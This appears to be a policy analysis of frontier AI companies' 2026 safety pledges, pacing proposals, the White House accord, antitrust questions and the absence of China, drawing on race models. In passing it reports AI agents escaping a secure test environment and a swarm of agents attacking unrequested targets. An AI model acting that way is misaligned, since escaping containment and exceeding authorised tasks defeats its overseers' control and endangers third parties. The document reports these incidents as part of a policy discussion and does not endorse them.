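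Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy dropped its promise to pause but added two conditional pledges, Billy Perrigo reported in Time. The company promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first pledge resembles the copying strategy in Han and colleagues' model, and if every company made it, they could all keep it while doing very little. The second depends on rivals' position in the race, so it could apply even if no rival showed any restraint, but Anthropic's leaders judge whether both parts of the condition are met. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. If its leaders agreed and also thought the risk was significant, their policy would call for a delay.

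In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual reciprocal promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The promise depends on both the rival's progress and its attention to safety, and OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies.

### The record of 2026

The table sets out what each public step in 2026 committed anyone to do.

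| Date | Who promised what | Condition | Who would check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour slowing | Others slow too | Nobody | Nothing |
| July | 1,171 employees asked the US government for help and promised nothing | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| 12 September | Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access | None | The evaluators | Evaluators can report it, subject to some redactions |
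| September | OpenAI said it would do the same | None stated | The evaluators | Evaluators can report it, subject to OpenAI's terms |
| 29 September | Six companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight | None | An auditor that each company hires | No legal penalty |
| 3 December | The same six agreed to dates for these steps | None | The same auditors | No penalty for missing a date |

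The Davos remarks had the reciprocal form that the models call for, but they were statements of preference and bound neither company.

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes the problem much as the models do. Its signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but they did not commit their companies to anything.

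John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. This could matter if the race is a coordination game, where trust can change the outcome. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argues that AI's growing role in building its successors could outpace people's ability to control it. It also cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Under Amodei's plan, frontier companies first admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments finally seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

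Anthropic committed only to the first step, opening itself to inspection, regardless of what its rivals did. The second step, pacing, still depends on rivals opening themselves to inspection too. This order makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where hidden progress can make an agreement to pace collapse. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment.

Other chief executives responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these posts gave a speed or a date. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A company gives up more by delaying a share sale than by posting, although it can have several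 reasons for the delay.

Altman's most definite promise was about evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him calling them a "great idea" and reports that OpenAI would follow suit. The programme OpenAI announced two months later gave its assessors narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Even so, it is the clearest case in the 2026 record of a company partly matching a rival's step. The step concerned disclosure, which slows a company much less than a limit on research would.

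It is less clear what the companies would slow. Amodei writes that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators confirming this, and that it does not mean halting training. By this definition, pacing is more like Karnofsky's if-then commitment than the fixed speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company could keep accelerating if its safety work went well, and its rivals would need to agree that it had.

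David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were a bid for regulatory capture. Whether this is a fair test depends on the type of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows alone loses ground, but in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, a leader risks little by slowing first if it can quickly see whether its rival reciprocates.

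By November Amodei had turned to legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He says Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps, which it hopes to formalize over time. A law that bound every American developer would largely remove the need for reciprocal conditions among them, because each could count on the others being bound too.

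Amodei also explains why Anthropic sometimes moves first, an approach he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. In the two-developer example, this would reduce g, the competitive penalty for spending more on safety. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.2, each developer would spend 0.8 instead of 0.5. With no penalty, each would spend 1, half the jointly best level. Spending would rise above 1 only if customers and recruits rewarded safety strongly enough to make it a competitive advantage. They would also have to see it, so this approach is better suited to spreading public practices than to raising hidden budgets.

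In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race for capability. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the most responsible practices are inadequate.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is the broadest pledge of the year and the least similar to those in the race models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their AI models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

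None of these promises depends on what the other signatories do or concerns the speed of AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* quotes the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Seventeen days earlier, the leaders of four of the six companies had endorsed slowing down.

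The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, Mascellino reports, and the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

On 3 December the White House task force and the companies agreed to deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes Semafor. Each company must form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*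 (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

The deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has failed to appoint an auditor by 1 January. But under the terms that Mascellino describes, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. A rival would learn that an audit had taken place but might not learn its result, so the accord does little to shorten the detection lag.

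The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This may be the most useful part of the agreement for conditional pledges, because common standards would help settle what counts as "comparable safeguards" in OpenAI's escape clause and "similar protocols" in Google DeepMind's framework.

A pledge closer to those in the race models might read: "We will use at most half of our compute for capability research as long as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published this same pledge and embedded evaluators confirm each month that they are keeping it. The limit lapses if an evaluator reports a breach, or 60 days after any company gives notice." It specifies a compute limit, the rivals it depends on, who verifies compliance, and what happens after a breach. No leading company appears to have published a pledge like this, partly because of competition law.

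### Whether competition law stands in the way

American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down by itself has not made an agreement, but a pledge to slow down if rivals do is an offer, and a rival that publicly accepts it may have made an agreement.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the first test of this argument. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies on behalf of other subscribers. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the others endorsed it, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also trace the coordination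 to the July statement.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. So by their account, OpenAI was free to pause its training that month after its agents escaped a secure test environment, which Fortune reported on 26 September. In the models, restraint is worthwhile on the condition that rivals also hold back, but that condition is what exposes it to a lawsuit.

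Amodei foresaw the problem and wrote that the government did not need to take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both may be right, because they were discussing different things. A company can admit evaluators or spend more on safety on its own, but a joint limit on speed needs some understanding with rivals.

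US officials have been cautious or hostile:

- In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies' "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports.
- On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.
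- Another senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.
- After AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports.

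None of these officials offered a waiver, and none said existing law forbids all safety cooperation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, citing the 1978 National Society of Professional Engineers case. The Supreme Court there rejected the engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected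 the public from unsafe buildings.

That precedent is a greater threat to limits on speed than to common safety standards, because limits on speed directly restrict what companies offer their customers. But those limits may also be more valuable than common standards, as they were in Gan's model of competing labs.

Companies could instead pace their development without any agreement, each responding to what it sees the others do. American courts generally do not treat parallel conduct alone as an illegal agreement, and the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model does not require an agreement. But firms that cannot talk to each other may end up racing. Legislation would avoid both the antitrust risk and this coordination problem, if Congress passed it.

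### Whether pledges protect incumbents

Ferguson objects that regulation would create "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports a related complaint from smaller developers, who were unhappy in August about a private rulebook that the government had discussed with the largest companies.

The objection applies more to rules than to pledges. A pledge that binds only its signatories slows the leading companies and leaves everyone else free to catch up, so a new entrant should welcome it. A rule that required every developer to house a team of evaluators would burden a small company more than a large one, although lawmakers could limit it to the frontier. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and both would leave companies liable for harm they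 cause through carelessness. An industry seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for either policy.

Karpf accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. A joint slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit Anthropic very well. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader slows or pauses until its rival catches up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He later added that Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

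A pledge can be good even if incumbents would profit from it. In the models, a pledge that no outsider can enforce lasts only if its signatories gain from keeping it. The public's concern is whether they provide real safety in return, which an outside evaluator can help judge.

### A pledge without China

The accord has no Chinese signatories, and Berkowitz notes that no one in China is having a similar moment of alarm. Sacks and others argue that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, saying that democracies can slow by no more than their companies' lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

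This limit is tight. Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment. Gan uses estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped completely, so American restraint alone might provide one extra year. Two years would require either restraint by China as well or a longer American lead, which Amodei hopes to protect with export controls on chips.

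American companies could pledge to pace only while their lead stayed above, say, four months. Evaluators could estimate the lead by testing released Chinese models, though they might miss unreleased ones. This condition would answer the objection that pacing lets China win the race, but the companies would have to stop pacing if China caught up, which might be when the danger was greatest.

Governments have promised each other much less. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline would not restrain either side. According to ABC News, he also has in mind further agreements, from the easiest to the hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then tests before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares the last to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while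 preserving each side's deterrent, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure the speed of research in a data centre.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which include a promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own thresholds. That promise concerns Zhipu's own models, so it gives American companies no assurance that Zhipu would slow down if they did.
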